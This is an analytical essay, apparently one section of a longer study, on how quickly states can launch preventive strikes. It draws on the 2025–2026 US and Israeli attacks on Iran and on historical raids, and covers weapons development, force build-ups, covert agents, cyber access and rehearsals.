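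Wartime priority let the engineers work on several solutions in parallel and leave the paperwork for later. They also did far less testing than usual. A new American bomb usually goes through about 30 drops before deployment, according to Kopp, and a full set of wind-tunnel tests could have taken two years. The team did the minimum in a week. After the war, the Air Force finished the tests and Texas Instruments wrote proper guidance software.

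Surge development can therefore work when engineers can build the missing weapon from parts they already have. At the start of 1991, an entirely new penetrator was still about 20 weeks away. The GBU-57 took 21 years, which was longer than necessary, because the Air Force had a bomb after seven and spent much of the remaining time improving it and waiting for an order. In 2002 the Air Force said it could produce Big BLU in four months if necessary. Nobody tested that claim, and Cole expected the Air Force to fit the bomb only to the B-52, which would have struggled against working air defenses. An emergency program might well have produced a cruder bomb much sooner than 2011.

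Haste is riskier in a preventive strike than in a war already under way, because an attacker that depends on surprise may get only one attempt, and the enemy may move equipment after a failure. At Taji, the lead crew missed and told the second aircraft to attack the primary target instead of its own. The crews could have returned another night because the coalition controlled the sky. The GBU-57 partially failed in 2017 on a test range, where engineers could study the failure.

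### Small stocks, few bombers and deeper tunnels

The Air Force had contracted for 20 GBU-57s by 2015. The current stock is classified, according to The War Zone's *New Fuzes For GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrators Requested By USAF*. The strike on Fordow used 12 bombs. A second site of the same kind would bring the total to 24, more than the 20 originally ordered.

Bunker-busting bombs are slow to replace. In February 2026 the Pentagon awarded Boeing a contract worth up to $61.5 million for tail kits, fuze systems and other parts, with completion expected between September 2028 and May 2030, according to the notice on HigherGov, a contracting database. On that schedule, the United States will have waited three to five years to replace bombs it used in one night. Only two companies make the huge steel casings, and in June 2026 the Air Force was looking for more suppliers, according to Shephard's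 *US Air Force seeks additional suppliers of bunker bomb warheads*.

The B-2 is the only aircraft that can use the GBU-57 in combat, so assigning those bombers to other tasks can delay an attack on a deep site. It is unclear whether the bomb would fit the smaller B-21, which is due to enter service within a few years. The Air Force wants a successor to the GBU-57 that weighs no more than 22,000 pounds (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon to Restock Massive Ordinance Penetrator Bombs Dropped by B-2s on Iran*, 2026). In 2025 it gave the engineering firm ARA and Boeing a two-year contract for prototypes (Breaking Defense, *Air Force taps ARA, Boeing team for next-gen bunker buster prototype*, 2025). In June 2026 it was still seeking contractors to help design and build the new bomb (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Reveals Designation for Next-Gen Bunker Buster, Seeks Sources*, 2026).

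The defender can dig in the meantime. Park (2026) writes in *Bunker Busters* that American adversaries have responded to precision weapons by hardening and burying so many activities that bunker busters, once a niche weapon, are now mainstream. Bombs can only get so heavy, because an aircraft has to carry them. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to reinvent the bunker-buster bomb* that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked in May 2026 for ideas for destroying buried targets by steering or amplifying shock waves. A usable bomb comes years after such a request. Until one exists, an attacker facing chambers too deep for the GBU-57 can bomb the entrances, shafts and power supply, but the defender may be able to repair them within months.

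## Forces, agents and computer access placed within reach

Pre-positioning means placing forces, supplies, agents or computer access within reach of a target before any order to attack. It helps an attacker who already has a current target file and a working bomb to get the bomb to the target and cope with the enemy's response. The United States had relatively few forces in the Middle East when President Trump threatened Iran on January 2, 2026, and it did not attack until February 28. It could probably have bombed Iran on any day in between, but in January it mainly lacked protection against Iranian retaliation.

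### What has to be near the target

In February 2026 the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) described what each type of aircraft gathering near Iran would do in an attack. F-35s would destroy radars and anti-aircraft missiles, F-22s would keep Iranian fighters away, and F-15Es would follow with heavy bombs. Ships and submarines would fire cruise missiles.

Fighters can't carry enough fuel to fly to a distant target, search the area and return, so they depend on tankers, which refuel them in flight. Israel has close to 300 fighters but only seven tankers, all old, according to *Israel's Fighter Force Stands To Be Far More Effective* (Trevithick, 2026). In June 2025 its pilots compensated with carefully planned routes and extra fuel tanks, which they apparently dropped when empty. Many reportedly landed almost out of fuel. By February 27, 2026, 14 American tankers had arrived at Ben Gurion, Israel's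 main airport. With more fuel available in the air, a fighter can carry heavier bombs or spend longer hunting for mobile missile launchers.

Squadrons also need bombs, spare parts and maintenance equipment. Flight trackers reported more than 80 C-17 cargo flights into the region between mid-January and mid-February. In *U.S. Military in the Middle East* (2026), CSIS, a Washington think tank, interpreted the cargo traffic as support for air squadrons, not as a sign that ground troops were coming. Rescue helicopters have to wait fairly close by, because enemy troops may find a downed crew within hours.

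Finally, the attacker has to defend its own bases and its partners' cities. American systems include Patriot and THAAD batteries on land and destroyers at sea, all of which fire interceptors at incoming missiles. As in the plans to invade Cuba, the attack can't begin until the slowest force that the leader insists on having is ready.

### The build-up of January and February 2026

Trump first threatened Iran over its protesters, promising to come to their rescue if the government killed them. The Navy had no aircraft carrier in the region then because it had sent the USS Gerald R. Ford to the Caribbean the previous October. CSIS judged that the United States could have carried out a punitive strike but could not have fully protected its partners, who feared retaliation.

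On January 14 Trump came close to ordering an attack. The military had advised staff to leave Al Udeid, the large American air base in Qatar. Pentagon aides expected to work late, but around 3:30 p.m. they heard that they could go home, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In Iran crisis, Trump confronted limits of U.S. military power* (2026). A source quoted in Dawn's *What prompted US to abort Iran strikes?* said, "The theatre was not ready." Pentagon officials had worried that they had too little firepower nearby to repel a major counterattack, and about 30,000 American troops were within Iran's reach. Israel had fired large numbers of interceptors during the June war and relied on American forces to help shoot down missiles, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked Trump to wait.

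The lack of defenses may not have been decisive. Trump had heard that Iran had cancelled 800 executions, and he doubted that the available options would have a clear result. Arab governments were also urging restraint. Another official said the military could have acted very quickly, but "the order didn't come."

The Navy ordered the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln to the Middle East around January 15. The next day it was still in the South China Sea, more than a week's voyage away. The Iranian government used the interval to crush the demonstrations. A carrier already in the region would have saved that time, though Trump might still have held back. He then turned to Iran's nuclear program, and on January 28 threatened another attack unless Iran negotiated.

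In early February, American officials said they could carry out limited strikes on Iran the same day if Trump ordered them, according to Israel Hayom's *The real reason delaying a US strike on Iran* (2026). Even with the aircraft carrier Lincoln in place, the larger attack he had asked for had to wait, partly because the Pentagon was still moving in air defenses for Israel, Arab allies and American troops (Seligman, *Before Any Strike on Iran, U.S. Needs to Bolster Air Defenses*, 2026).

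The Ford received orders to return from the Caribbean on February 12. The United States and Israel planned to attack on February 21 but postponed, according to Axios' *U.S. and Israel delayed original Iran strike by a week, officials say* (2026). Officials variously blamed bad weather and the need to coordinate better with the Israeli military. The original date suggests that commanders considered the force nearly ready 38 days after Trump decided on January 14 to hold back and build up. Yet CSIS still described the Ford as on its way on February 24, and the 14 tankers reached Ben Gurion only in the week after the missed date. Either the planners had been willing to start with less, or part of the coordination problem was that some forces had not arrived.

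General Caine said the repositioning took place over the previous 30 days, though the Lincoln had sailed about six weeks before the attack. In a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), he listed thousands of troops, hundreds of fighters, dozens of tankers and two carrier groups. Commanders had also quietly moved civilians and non-essential staff out of the way. Trump gave the go order on February 27, and more than 100 aircraft took off in the first wave the next morning.

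CSIS had concluded days earlier that the force was too small for an air campaign of several weeks, which would need a large and slow build-up of supplies, but the war went on for weeks. CSIS had counted only American forces, and reinforcements kept arriving after the fighting began. Caine said on March 2 that more would arrive that day. An attacker that can keep its supply routes open needs to have in place beforehand only what it will use in the first days.

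The build-up did not fully solve the defensive problem. Between March and May, Iranian strikes hit about 225 structures or pieces of military equipment at 15 American sites, according to satellite images cited in *Not Bottlenecks, But Strategic Opportunities* (Tobin, 2026). AP (2026) reported that in March the Pentagon was still moving Patriot missiles from Europe to the region.

### Bombers flown from Missouri

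In June 2025, seven US B-2s flew 18 hours from Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri to strike Iran, then returned home. Tankers more than doubled the bombers' range, to over 13,000 miles, and removed the need for a forward base, according to Air Mobility Command's *AMC and AFGSC commanders recognize tanker support for Operation Midnight Hammer*.

The tankers did have to move. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tankers Deploy to Europe as US Weighs Options in Israel-Iran War* reported that more than two dozen had flown to Spain, Germany and other parts of Europe by June 16, five days before the strike. Anyone could follow them on flight-tracking websites. Iran could see that an attack was possible, so the planners concentrated on hiding its timing. Some B-2s flew west over the Pacific as decoys while the strike force flew east with little radio traffic. Two days before the strike, Trump had announced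 that he would decide "within the next two weeks". An adviser called this "a headfake" in Axios' *It was a headfake* (2025), although Trump was apparently still willing to cancel the mission if diplomacy made progress.

The raid also relied on forces near Iran. A submarine in the region fired more than two dozen cruise missiles, and fighters flew ahead of the bombers to look for enemy aircraft and missile batteries. More than 125 aircraft took part, according to the briefing in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). Caine acknowledged that the American approach route had benefited from a week and a half of Israeli operations. If Iran's air defenses had been intact, the United States would probably have needed more aircraft nearby or had to accept more risk to the bombers.

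Two days after the raid, Iran fired roughly a dozen missiles at Al Udeid, after signaling its intentions in advance. The Americans had moved most people off the base and left two Patriot batteries with about 44 soldiers to defend it, according to Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025). In January 2026 Iran warned Gulf governments that its next response would be less restrained, which helps explain why the second build-up was so much larger.

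| | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Damage three nuclear sites in one night | Destroy missile forces, the navy and other military targets in a longer campaign |
| Main strike force | Seven B-2s from Missouri | More than 100 aircraft in the first wave, from land and sea, and later B-2s from the United States |
| Tankers | Dozens, some of them moved to Europe days earlier | Dozens, including 14 at Ben Gurion |
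| Protection against retaliation | Staff moved off Al Udeid, two Patriot batteries left there | Weeks of moving in air defenses, two carrier groups, non-essential staff sent away |
| Main way of hiding the attack | Decoy bombers and a misleading public deadline | Talks in Geneva that left the date uncertain |

Officials disagree about whether the Geneva talks were meant to deceive. One Israeli official told Axios that the talks served to pass the time until the new strike date, while two American officials denied that they were a ruse.

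Nearby bases mainly let an attacker strike repeatedly. A B-2 needs about 37 hours for the round trip, so even without maintenance it can't attack more than once every day and a half. According to Tobin's figures, 240 American aircraft at Ovda, an air base in southern Israel, flew about 4,300 missions during the 2026 war, or roughly 18 each. More than 2,580 were combat missions to Iran. A state with long-range bombers may be able to strike one or two sites preventively without nearby bases if it has tankers, escorts and a way to absorb the response, but few air forces have such bombers.

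### Weapons and agents inside Iran

Israel hid weapons in Iran before attacking it in June 2025. Early on June 13, about 70 commandos attacked anti-aircraft batteries and missile launchers with drones and missiles. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had recruited them in Iran and neighboring countries. Israeli intelligence officials told ProPublica that these attacks were pivotal in letting the air force bomb Iran repeatedly without losing a plane.

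An Israeli security source described three parts of the operation against Iran in Ynetnews' *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals*. Mossad teams had left guided weapons in open areas near anti-aircraft batteries and activated them remotely when the air campaign began. Other weapons fired from vehicles that agents had smuggled into Iran. Agents had also set up a base near Tehran, from which they launched explosive drones at missiles that threatened Israel.

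How long this took is unclear because the published figures cover different parts of the work. Agents brought in parts for hundreds of drones in suitcases and trucks over several months and assembled them inside Iran, according to Ynetnews' *In suitcases and trucks*. ProPublica reports that Mossad planned the attack for more than a year. In Arab News' *How Israel used spies, smuggled drones and AI* (2025), a former intelligence officer estimated that the groundwork by Mossad and the military took at least three years. The smuggling also relied on contacts Mossad already had among smugglers in all seven countries that border Iran.

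Money could probably speed up the deliveries more than the recruitment. A government that waits for a crisis to start recruiting would have to trust people it had barely tested. According to a former Mossad officer, handlers usually begin by asking a recruit for something trivial and move on to larger tasks if that goes well. Psychologists assess the candidates, and examiners give them lie-detector tests before and after they begin work. One commando, a young Iranian whom ProPublica identifies as S.T., trained abroad for months and slipped back into Iran just before the attack.

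Once the teams were in position, they could hit Iranian batteries at close range, before the crews had time to react. Without them, the air force would have had to attack more of the batteries itself, at greater risk to its planes. But the agents could do little against Fordow. Israeli planners considered smuggling elite soldiers to the site to storm it and blow up the centrifuges. Mossad's director, David Barnea, thought the plan far too risky, and Israeli leaders came to hope that American bombers would destroy the site.

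Hidden weapons are also difficult to use twice. Within days of the attack, Iran's police chief said officers had found several vehicles carrying small drones. If the police had found one a month earlier, they might have uncovered other teams and warned the air-defense crews. Most details come from Israeli officials who had reason to make Iran's leaders distrust their own people. Reporters could not verify every detail, but a former head of research at Mossad confirmed the basic account on the record.

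### Access to computer networks

A state can also gain access to a rival's computer networks in peacetime and save it for a war. Early in Barack Obama's presidency, the United States prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and important parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and fighting broke out. Sanger and Mazzetti report in *U.S. Had Cyberattack Plan If Iran Nuclear Dispute Led to Conflict* that the plan involved thousands of people and tens of millions of dollars, and included placing electronic implants in Iranian networks.

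The plan was meant to give Obama options short of full-scale war if Iran attacked the United States or its allies. It could also have helped a bombing campaign, because air-defense crews who can't communicate are slower to respond. The same reporters wrote in 2016 that the government shelved it after the 2015 nuclear agreement. In *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack*, Lin (2016) asked what should happen once such a plan becomes public. The target would probably search its networks and remove whatever it finds.

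American cyber and space units acted first in February 2026. Caine said they disrupted Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond before the aircraft struck. He did not say how they did so or how long they had prepared, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of their access dated from Nitro Zeus.

China may have made the same kind of preparation against the United States. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had entered networks serving communications, energy, transport and water. The group's choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that it wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war. In some cases it had kept its access for at least five years. China denies responsibility. If the American assessment is right, China could use the access to slow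 American forces moving to Asia, or to make a president more hesitant to send them.

Computer access involves almost no travel time after the go order, and a government can maintain it without parking aircraft where satellites will see them. It is less dependable than a squadron at a nearby base because the target may replace its equipment or discover the intrusion, and the attacker can't fully test the effect without revealing its access. A planner who counts on a blackout therefore needs a way to continue if the power stays on.

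### The costs of staying ready

CSIS counted 292 ships in the US Navy in February 2026, of which 49 were at sea on operations. Most of the rest were in port, in maintenance or in training. Twenty of the 49, or 41 percent, were in or near the Middle East, which left 29 for all other regions. With about one ship in six on operations, keeping 20 in the region permanently would take about 120 ships. The Navy can exceed that ratio for a while by extending deployments and postponing maintenance, but it then has fewer ships ready later.

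Crews and aircraft wear out too. The Pentagon had mobilized members of the Vermont Air National Guard for the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, and they then took their F-35s across the Atlantic instead of going home. Trevithick argues that Israel would eventually have had to slow its June 2025 attacks, partly because its few old tankers were overworked. RANE warned in February 2026 that the United States could not sustain its build-up indefinitely and would face a "use it or lose it" dilemma.

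Forces close enough to attack Iran are often within its reach. In February, bases beyond the range of Iran's shorter-range missiles were already becoming crowded. In March, an Iranian strike damaged five American tankers in Saudi Arabia. The Air Force later moved many tankers to Israel, which has stronger missile defenses, and by August it reportedly planned to keep about 100 there, a fifth of the American fleet. Israeli military bases did not have enough suitable parking, so dozens went to civilian airports. Tobin, whose institute favors more American bases in Israel, puts the cost to the country's airports authority at $229 million.

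Interceptors may be the hardest part of a deployment to sustain. Before the war, Caine warned Trump that a major campaign would drastically reduce stocks of weapons and interceptors, and saw no clear way to replace them quickly, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump's hawkish thinking aligned with Netanyahu's*. The Pentagon used more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors, at over $4 million each, according to figures cited in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves Missile Defenses to Middle East*. That comes to more than $4.8 billion. The Pentagon also took interceptors from South Korea, where they help deter North Korea.

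In the summer of 2026, Trump called off another large air campaign after about three days of preparation and debate, although the missiles were ready and the military had chosen its targets. Alhurra (2026) lists resource constraints, pressure from allies and late diplomacy among the reasons. Trump cited the allies' advice. According to a report described in *Did shortage of interceptor missiles stop US strike on Iran?* (Goff, 2026), the United States had by then used nearly 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors and about half its Patriots. In January the Pentagon had eased the shortage by moving defenses from other regions, but by August it had far fewer interceptors left to move.

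## Rehearsals: what practice adds to a written plan

Forces can reach their bases on time, with good target files and suitable bombs, and still fail because they have never carried out the operation together. Rehearsal took 20 of the 221 days in the invented example, so a leader in a hurry would be tempted to skip it.

### What practice can test

Planners often learn only in practice that an assumption is wrong. In November 1979, after Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, the American military began preparing to rescue the hostages by helicopter. It paired Navy pilots who knew the chosen helicopter, a minesweeping model, with Marines who knew assault missions. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), the first joint exercise, in mid-December, went badly because the crews had trouble navigating at night. The task force replaced nine pilots.

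Practice also improves timing between units that depend on each other. Suppose an operation has ten steps that must all succeed, and each step's chance of success is independent of the others. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole operation succeeds about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). If practice raises each step to 99 percent, the operation succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

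When a step fails anyway, crews need to know what to do without waiting for instructions. Before attacking Iran in June 2025, the Israeli air force trained on the assumption that it would lose at least one jet, an officer said in Ynet's *Israeli Air Force raced to ready aging jets*. The air force also set up teams to investigate any malfunction within 48 to 72 hours, because in peacetime some faults would have grounded whole fleets for weeks.

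Rehearsals can also give leaders evidence that an operation will work, if someone they trust watches them. William Odom, a general on the National Security Council staff, had encouraged President Carter's national security adviser to have confidence in the 1980 Iran hostage rescue attempt. He later admitted in *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff* that he had seen too little of the rehearsals to judge. Seeing more might not have been enough, because a plan that would fail one time in three still has about a 30 percent chance of getting through three rehearsals in a row.

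How much a rehearsal reveals depends on its type.

| Kind of practice | What it tests well | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise, in which commanders talk through the operation and respond to invented setbacks | Who decides what, gaps in the plan | Whether crews and machines can do their tasks |
| Full-scale practice on a replica | Speed and coordination at the target | The journey, a real enemy, anything the replica gets wrong |
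| Long-range flying exercise | Fuel, refueling, navigation, endurance | Enemy defenses, conditions on the actual route |
| Smaller real operation against the same enemy | Planning under pressure, weapons, the enemy's reactions | Tasks that only the larger operation requires |

### The raid on Caracas

On January 3, 2026, American troops captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro at his compound in Caracas. The raid was meant to bring him to trial and was not a preventive strike, but officials have been unusually open about how the troops rehearsed it.

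Dawn's *Mock house, CIA source and Special Forces* (2026) reports that the CIA had a small team in Venezuela from August. The military's Joint Special Operations Command built a full-scale replica of the compound in Kentucky, where troops practised blowing through steel doors faster and faster, according to a New York Times report cited by WDRB, a Louisville television station. Kinnard and Price's *More than 150 U.S. military aircraft were used in the operation* (2026) reports that President Trump said the practice house was identical to the real one, including the steel. The Army's special operations helicopter regiment also flew what the Pentagon called training missions near the Venezuelan coast, according to The Boston Globe's *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026).

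Navy Times noted that officials have not confirmed which units took part, so the details of the replica come from Trump and unnamed sources. General Caine did confirm that the forces had rehearsed for months. Defense One's *How ‘Absolute Resolve’ harnessed 150 aircraft and more* (2026) gives his account that they began to plan and rehearse while intelligence teams were still studying Maduro's habits. In the invented example, rehearsal could not begin until the target work was complete. Overlapping the two saves time, but troops may have to repeat some practice when the intelligence changes.

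Caine said the force was "set" in early December, about a month before the raid. Commanders considered Christmas Day but put the raid off because the military was bombing targets in Nigeria. Clouds and wind over Caracas then delayed the raid several more days, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Maduro was also moving among six to eight locations, and a replica of one compound would have been much less useful if he had been at another.

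The force was probably not complete in early December. In the last days before the raid, the United States sent more special operations aircraft, electronic warfare planes and rescue helicopters to the region. Caine may have meant that the core units had finished rehearsing and could have gone with less support. Trump approved the operation several days in advance and left the timing to the military. The helicopters landed a little over two hours after his final go order.

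According to Trump, the troops got through the steel doors in "a matter of seconds." Maduro reached a steel-walled safe room but could not close its door in time. The troops had brought blowtorches in case he managed to shut it. Venezuelan fire hit one helicopter, which kept flying, and about half a dozen American soldiers were injured. No Americans died, but Venezuela's vice president said some Venezuelan civilians and soldiers had.

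The practice on steel doors probably helped, since a slower team might have had to cut its way into the safe room under fire. But the Americans had also bombed the air defenses, blacked out much of the city and kept the element of surprise, so nobody can say how much rehearsal contributed to the success. Modern War Institute's *Eight Military Takeaways from the Maduro Raid* cautions against drawing wider conclusions from a narrow raid by highly trained, exceptionally equipped units. Bomber crews attacking a nuclear plant would need to practise the flight and would have little use for a replica of the plant's corridors.

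### The 1980 rescue, practised in pieces

The plan to free the hostages in Tehran required eight helicopters to fly nearly 600 nautical miles from the aircraft carrier Nimitz to Desert One, a refueling site in the Iranian desert. There they would meet C-130 transport planes carrying fuel and the rescue troops. On the night of April 24, 1980, one crew abandoned its helicopter after a warning of rotor-blade failure. A second helicopter turned back in a dust cloud, and a third reached Desert One with a broken hydraulic pump. That left five working helicopters, one fewer than the minimum, so the commander called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter struck a C-130, and eight men died.

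Six senior officers, led by retired Admiral James Holloway, reviewed the mission for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They found that the units had practised every segment of the plan but had never rehearsed it as a whole. The units trained far apart. After some joint exercises, the C-130 crews flew straight home and sent in their comments instead of discussing problems in person with the helicopter crews. The last desert refueling test, less than two weeks before the mission, involved four helicopters and one or two C-130s.

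Desert One was larger and more confusing. With 28 aircraft engines running in the dark, people struggled to hear each other or the radio. Some helicopter pilots did not know who was giving them orders, or whether that person had the authority to give them. According to Odom, the officer in charge of the site had received the job too late to plan or rehearse it. The Holloway group thought a full rehearsal would probably have exposed these weaknesses.

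It is less clear that a full rehearsal would have saved the mission. The group concluded that no single action or omission had caused the failure, and that better command arrangements at Desert One would not have changed the outcome. It attributed the decision to abort to poor visibility on the way and more helicopter failures than expected. Crews rehearsing in the American West would have encountered the same kind of dust only by chance. The planners had a table showing how often suspended dust occurred in Iran, but security rules kept the weather forecasters away from the pilots, who said nobody had warned them.

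Even problems that came up in training did not always lead to better preparation. Crews had seen the rotor-blade warning that stopped the first helicopter, but nobody had studied how dangerous it was. The Holloway group later found that this model had flown more than 38,000 hours without a cracked blade spar, the part that the warning system monitors. Had the crew known this, they might have flown on, giving the mission the six working helicopters it needed. But dust had delayed some helicopters by up to 85 minutes, so the mission might still have failed later because it ran out of darkness.

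The task force did not hold a full rehearsal because its commander feared leaks, the plan kept changing, and the force had to be ready for an order at almost any time from mid-December. The crews went through several overlapping training programs of two or three weeks instead of a single five-month program. The pressure to be ready immediately made it harder to build a more capable force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Desert One*, a participant named Kyle recalls that the force was "slow coming together as a team."

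### Israel's long-range practice

Eight Israeli F-16s with bombs and six F-15 escorts attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981. They flew about 600 miles to the target without refueling in the air, so a mistake about fuel could have led to the loss of aircraft. The pilots later said they had spent months practising long flights at low level. Israel had received its first F-16s only in July 1980, so the crews were also learning a new aircraft. The government called off an attempt on May 10 as the crews were about to leave, and they had to stay in practice for another four weeks.

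In early June 2008, more than 100 Israeli fighters took part in an exercise over the eastern Mediterranean and Greece. The New York Times reported that month that tankers and rescue helicopters had flown more than 900 miles, about the distance from Israel to the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz. American officials saw the exercise as practice for an attack on Iran, though Israel may also have meant it as a message to other governments. Israel did not bomb Natanz until 17 years later. By then many of the pilots would have left front-line flying, but the air force could keep what it had learned about tankers, routes and maintenance.

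Smaller attacks in 2024 gave Israel practice against a real enemy. In April the air force prepared to strike one Russian-made S-300 air-defense battery in Iran, but diplomatic constraints ruled out the planned route. Staff worked out a new route and refueling stops overnight and reassessed the anti-aircraft threats, according to *The Israeli Air Force's defining moment that brought Iran to its knees* (Ilnai, 2025). On October 26 Israel destroyed the four remaining S-300 batteries and struck factories involved in making missiles.

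The October attack was retaliation for an Iranian missile barrage, and Israeli officials do not appear to have called it a rehearsal, but it let planners and crews try long flights and attacks on air defenses before the larger operation. In 2025 Israel wanted its pilots to circle over Iran for days, looking for missile launchers and dropping cheap bombs on them. Neither 2024 strike had tested this, the riskiest part of the war, because the aircraft fired from outside Iranian airspace both times. The Iranians could also learn from the 2024 attacks, and by June 2025 they had moved about 15 batteries to the western border.

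Israel held its main rehearsal in March 2025. Dozens of fighters carrying bombs flew across Syria to its northeastern corner and turned back. A senior officer told Ilnai that the air force wanted to practise the full operation at least once, over a distance comparable to the flight to Iran. The air force had finished its battle plan by January, when the intelligence teams' work on targets was stalled, and aimed to be fully ready in April.

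In late 2024 inspectors made surprise visits to Israeli squadrons and found jets that were fit for short trips to Gaza or Lebanon but needed repairs before they could fly missions of 930 miles each way, according to Ynet. Manufacturers no longer made some of the parts. Israel asked friendly countries for spares and 3D-printed others, and some crucial items arrived only a day or two before the attack. Several fighters and tankers still malfunctioned in flight during the war, but Israel lost no manned aircraft.

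### How long practice stays useful

Some lessons from rehearsal stay useful longer than others. Pilots can use night refueling skills against many targets, but memorizing a doorway no longer helps a soldier if the house is rebuilt. The March 2025 flight was still useful in June because the distance to Iran had not changed, although planners had to keep updating the positions of Iranian batteries.

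A change of season can also make a plan unworkable. In 1980 the helicopters needed eight hours of darkness, plus an hour in reserve. By May 1 the night would have lasted 9 hours and 16 minutes, leaving 16 minutes to spare. By May 10 the planners expected temperatures of about 30°C, which would have reduced the helicopters' lift and required more helicopters and C-130s than the force had trained with. The task force could not launch at seven days' notice until March 28, so it had little more than a month to use what it had practised.

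Units also lose people who have rehearsed. In a unit of 40 pilots who each stay for two years, with departures spread evenly, 10 would be newcomers who had missed the rehearsal after six months, and 20 after a year. To keep at least three-quarters of the pilots practised in the mission, a commander would have to repeat the rehearsal every six months, or sooner if the target changed.

Commanders can preserve more of this experience by having newcomers overlap with the people they replace. In 1980, after the failed rescue, the task force was preparing for another mission, code-named Snowbird. A document published by the State Department recommended bringing in the new commander and staff from August 15, having them join the September training, and handing over the mission on November 1, which would have given them 11 weeks to learn from their predecessors.

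Permanent units also help. The Holloway group criticized the Joint Chiefs for assembling a task force almost from nothing, and recommended a standing one with its own staff and some assigned forces. The Department of War's *Failed Iran Hostage Rescue Continues to Teach Lessons 45 Years Later* (2025) links the failure to the creation of US Special Operations Command and to better joint training. A permanent unit can preserve shared procedures as its members change, so rehearsals can focus mainly on what is new about the target. Such continuity probably helped the force that went to Caracas.

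Keeping a rehearsed force ready takes it away from other work. Israel armed some of its aircraft for use against Iran well in advance, so those aircraft could not fly other missions while Israel was fighting in Gaza, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen.

### Who can take part without giving the plan away

Each additional person who practises an operation could reveal it, and an enemy may notice the exercise itself. The 1980 planners therefore told people only what they needed to know for their own roles. Radvanyi, a US Air Force officer, argues in the study *Operation Eagle Claw* that this extreme division of information caused problems for planners and participants. The Holloway group found secrecy the hardest issue to judge. It thought units could have trained together more often under good cover stories, but admitted that nobody could know at what point the secret would have come out. The task force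 kept its secret until after the mission failed.

Secrecy was easier for Israel in 2025 than for the hostage rescuers, who had to hide any sign of a rescue because guards who suspected one could have moved the hostages. Iran already expected an attack, so the Israeli air force could let Iranian radar operators see its aircraft over Syria as long as it hid the date. Only a few senior officers knew whether or when the operation would happen. Many others received orders to report to their bases only hours beforehand.

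Some people can prepare for a strike without knowing the target. An Israeli F-15 technician born in Iran worked for months on the jets that would bomb Iran, and learned their target only after the attack. But in the 1980 US attempt to rescue hostages in Iran, the helicopter pilots needed to discuss the route with the weather forecasters, and security rules prevented it.

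## Comparing how long strikes took with and without preparation

In the invented example, full preparation cut the time from order to strike from 221 days to 1. Real operations are harder to compare, because the same mission has seldom been attempted both with and without preparation. The table covers ten operations by the United States, Israel or both. Four were preventive, and a fifth was partly so.

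Strike dates are in the target's local time, but clock times are Eastern. Day counts are differences between calendar dates. A cell is blank if the time is unconfirmed or there was no single event to count from.

| Operation | Preventive? | Trigger | Go order | Strike | Trigger to strike | Order to strike | Prior preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entebbe rescue, 1976 | No | Hijacking, June 27 | | July 3 | 6 days | | Almost none for this target |
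| Libya, 1986 | No | Berlin bombing, April 5 | April 12 | April 15 | 10 days | About 2 days | Two carrier groups in the Mediterranean |
| Afghanistan and Sudan, 1998 | Partly | Embassy bombings, August 7 | Early on August 20 | August 20 | 13 days | Under a day | Earlier warnings about the Sudanese factory |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | No | Attacks of September 11 | | October 7 | 26 days | | A three-year strategy, not yet begun |
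| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Yes | Photographs from inside the site, March | | September 6 | About 6 months | | |
| Syria, 2017 | No | Chemical attack, April 4 | | April 7 | 3 days | | Destroyers in the Mediterranean |
| Israel on Iran, June 2025 | Yes | | Night of June 12–13 | June 13 | | Hours | Months of planning, years of intelligence |
| US on Iran, June 2025 | Yes | Israel's attack, June 13 | June 20, about 5 p.m. | June 22 | 9 days | About 26 hours | Fordow file since 2009, purpose-built bomb |
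| Maduro raid, 2026 | No | | January 2, 10:46 p.m. | January 3 | | 2 hours 15 minutes | Months of tracking and rehearsal |
| US and Israel on Iran, February 2026 | Yes | Trump's first threat, January 2 | February 27, 3:38 p.m. | February 28 | 57 days | 9 hours 37 minutes | Years of planning, a recent war with Iran |

Official labels are a poor guide to which strikes were preventive. President Reagan's order to attack Libya called for "pre-emptive action" (The White House, *Counter-Terrorist Operations Against Libya*, 1986), and his report to Congress used the same term (War Powers Resolution Reporting Project, *Report 19860416A*, 1986). Although the order also mentioned further attacks "planned for imminent execution", the immediate cause was a bombing that had already happened, and Libya was not about to gain a new capability.

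In *Address to the Nation on Military Action Against Terrorist Sites*, Clinton (1998) also cited an "imminent threat" when he struck sites linked to Osama bin Laden after the bombing of two US embassies in Africa. One target, a factory in Sudan, fits the definition of prevention better. Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, wrote in an article quoted by The Washington Times (2005) that bin Laden had been seeking chemical weapons.

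The attacks on Iran are clearer cases. Around the time of the June 2025 attack, Prime Minister Netanyahu acknowledged that Iran was months or a year away from a nuclear weapon, according to The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*. In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that Iran was building missiles and drones as a "conventional shield" behind which it could develop a bomb.

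### Two operations, hour by hour

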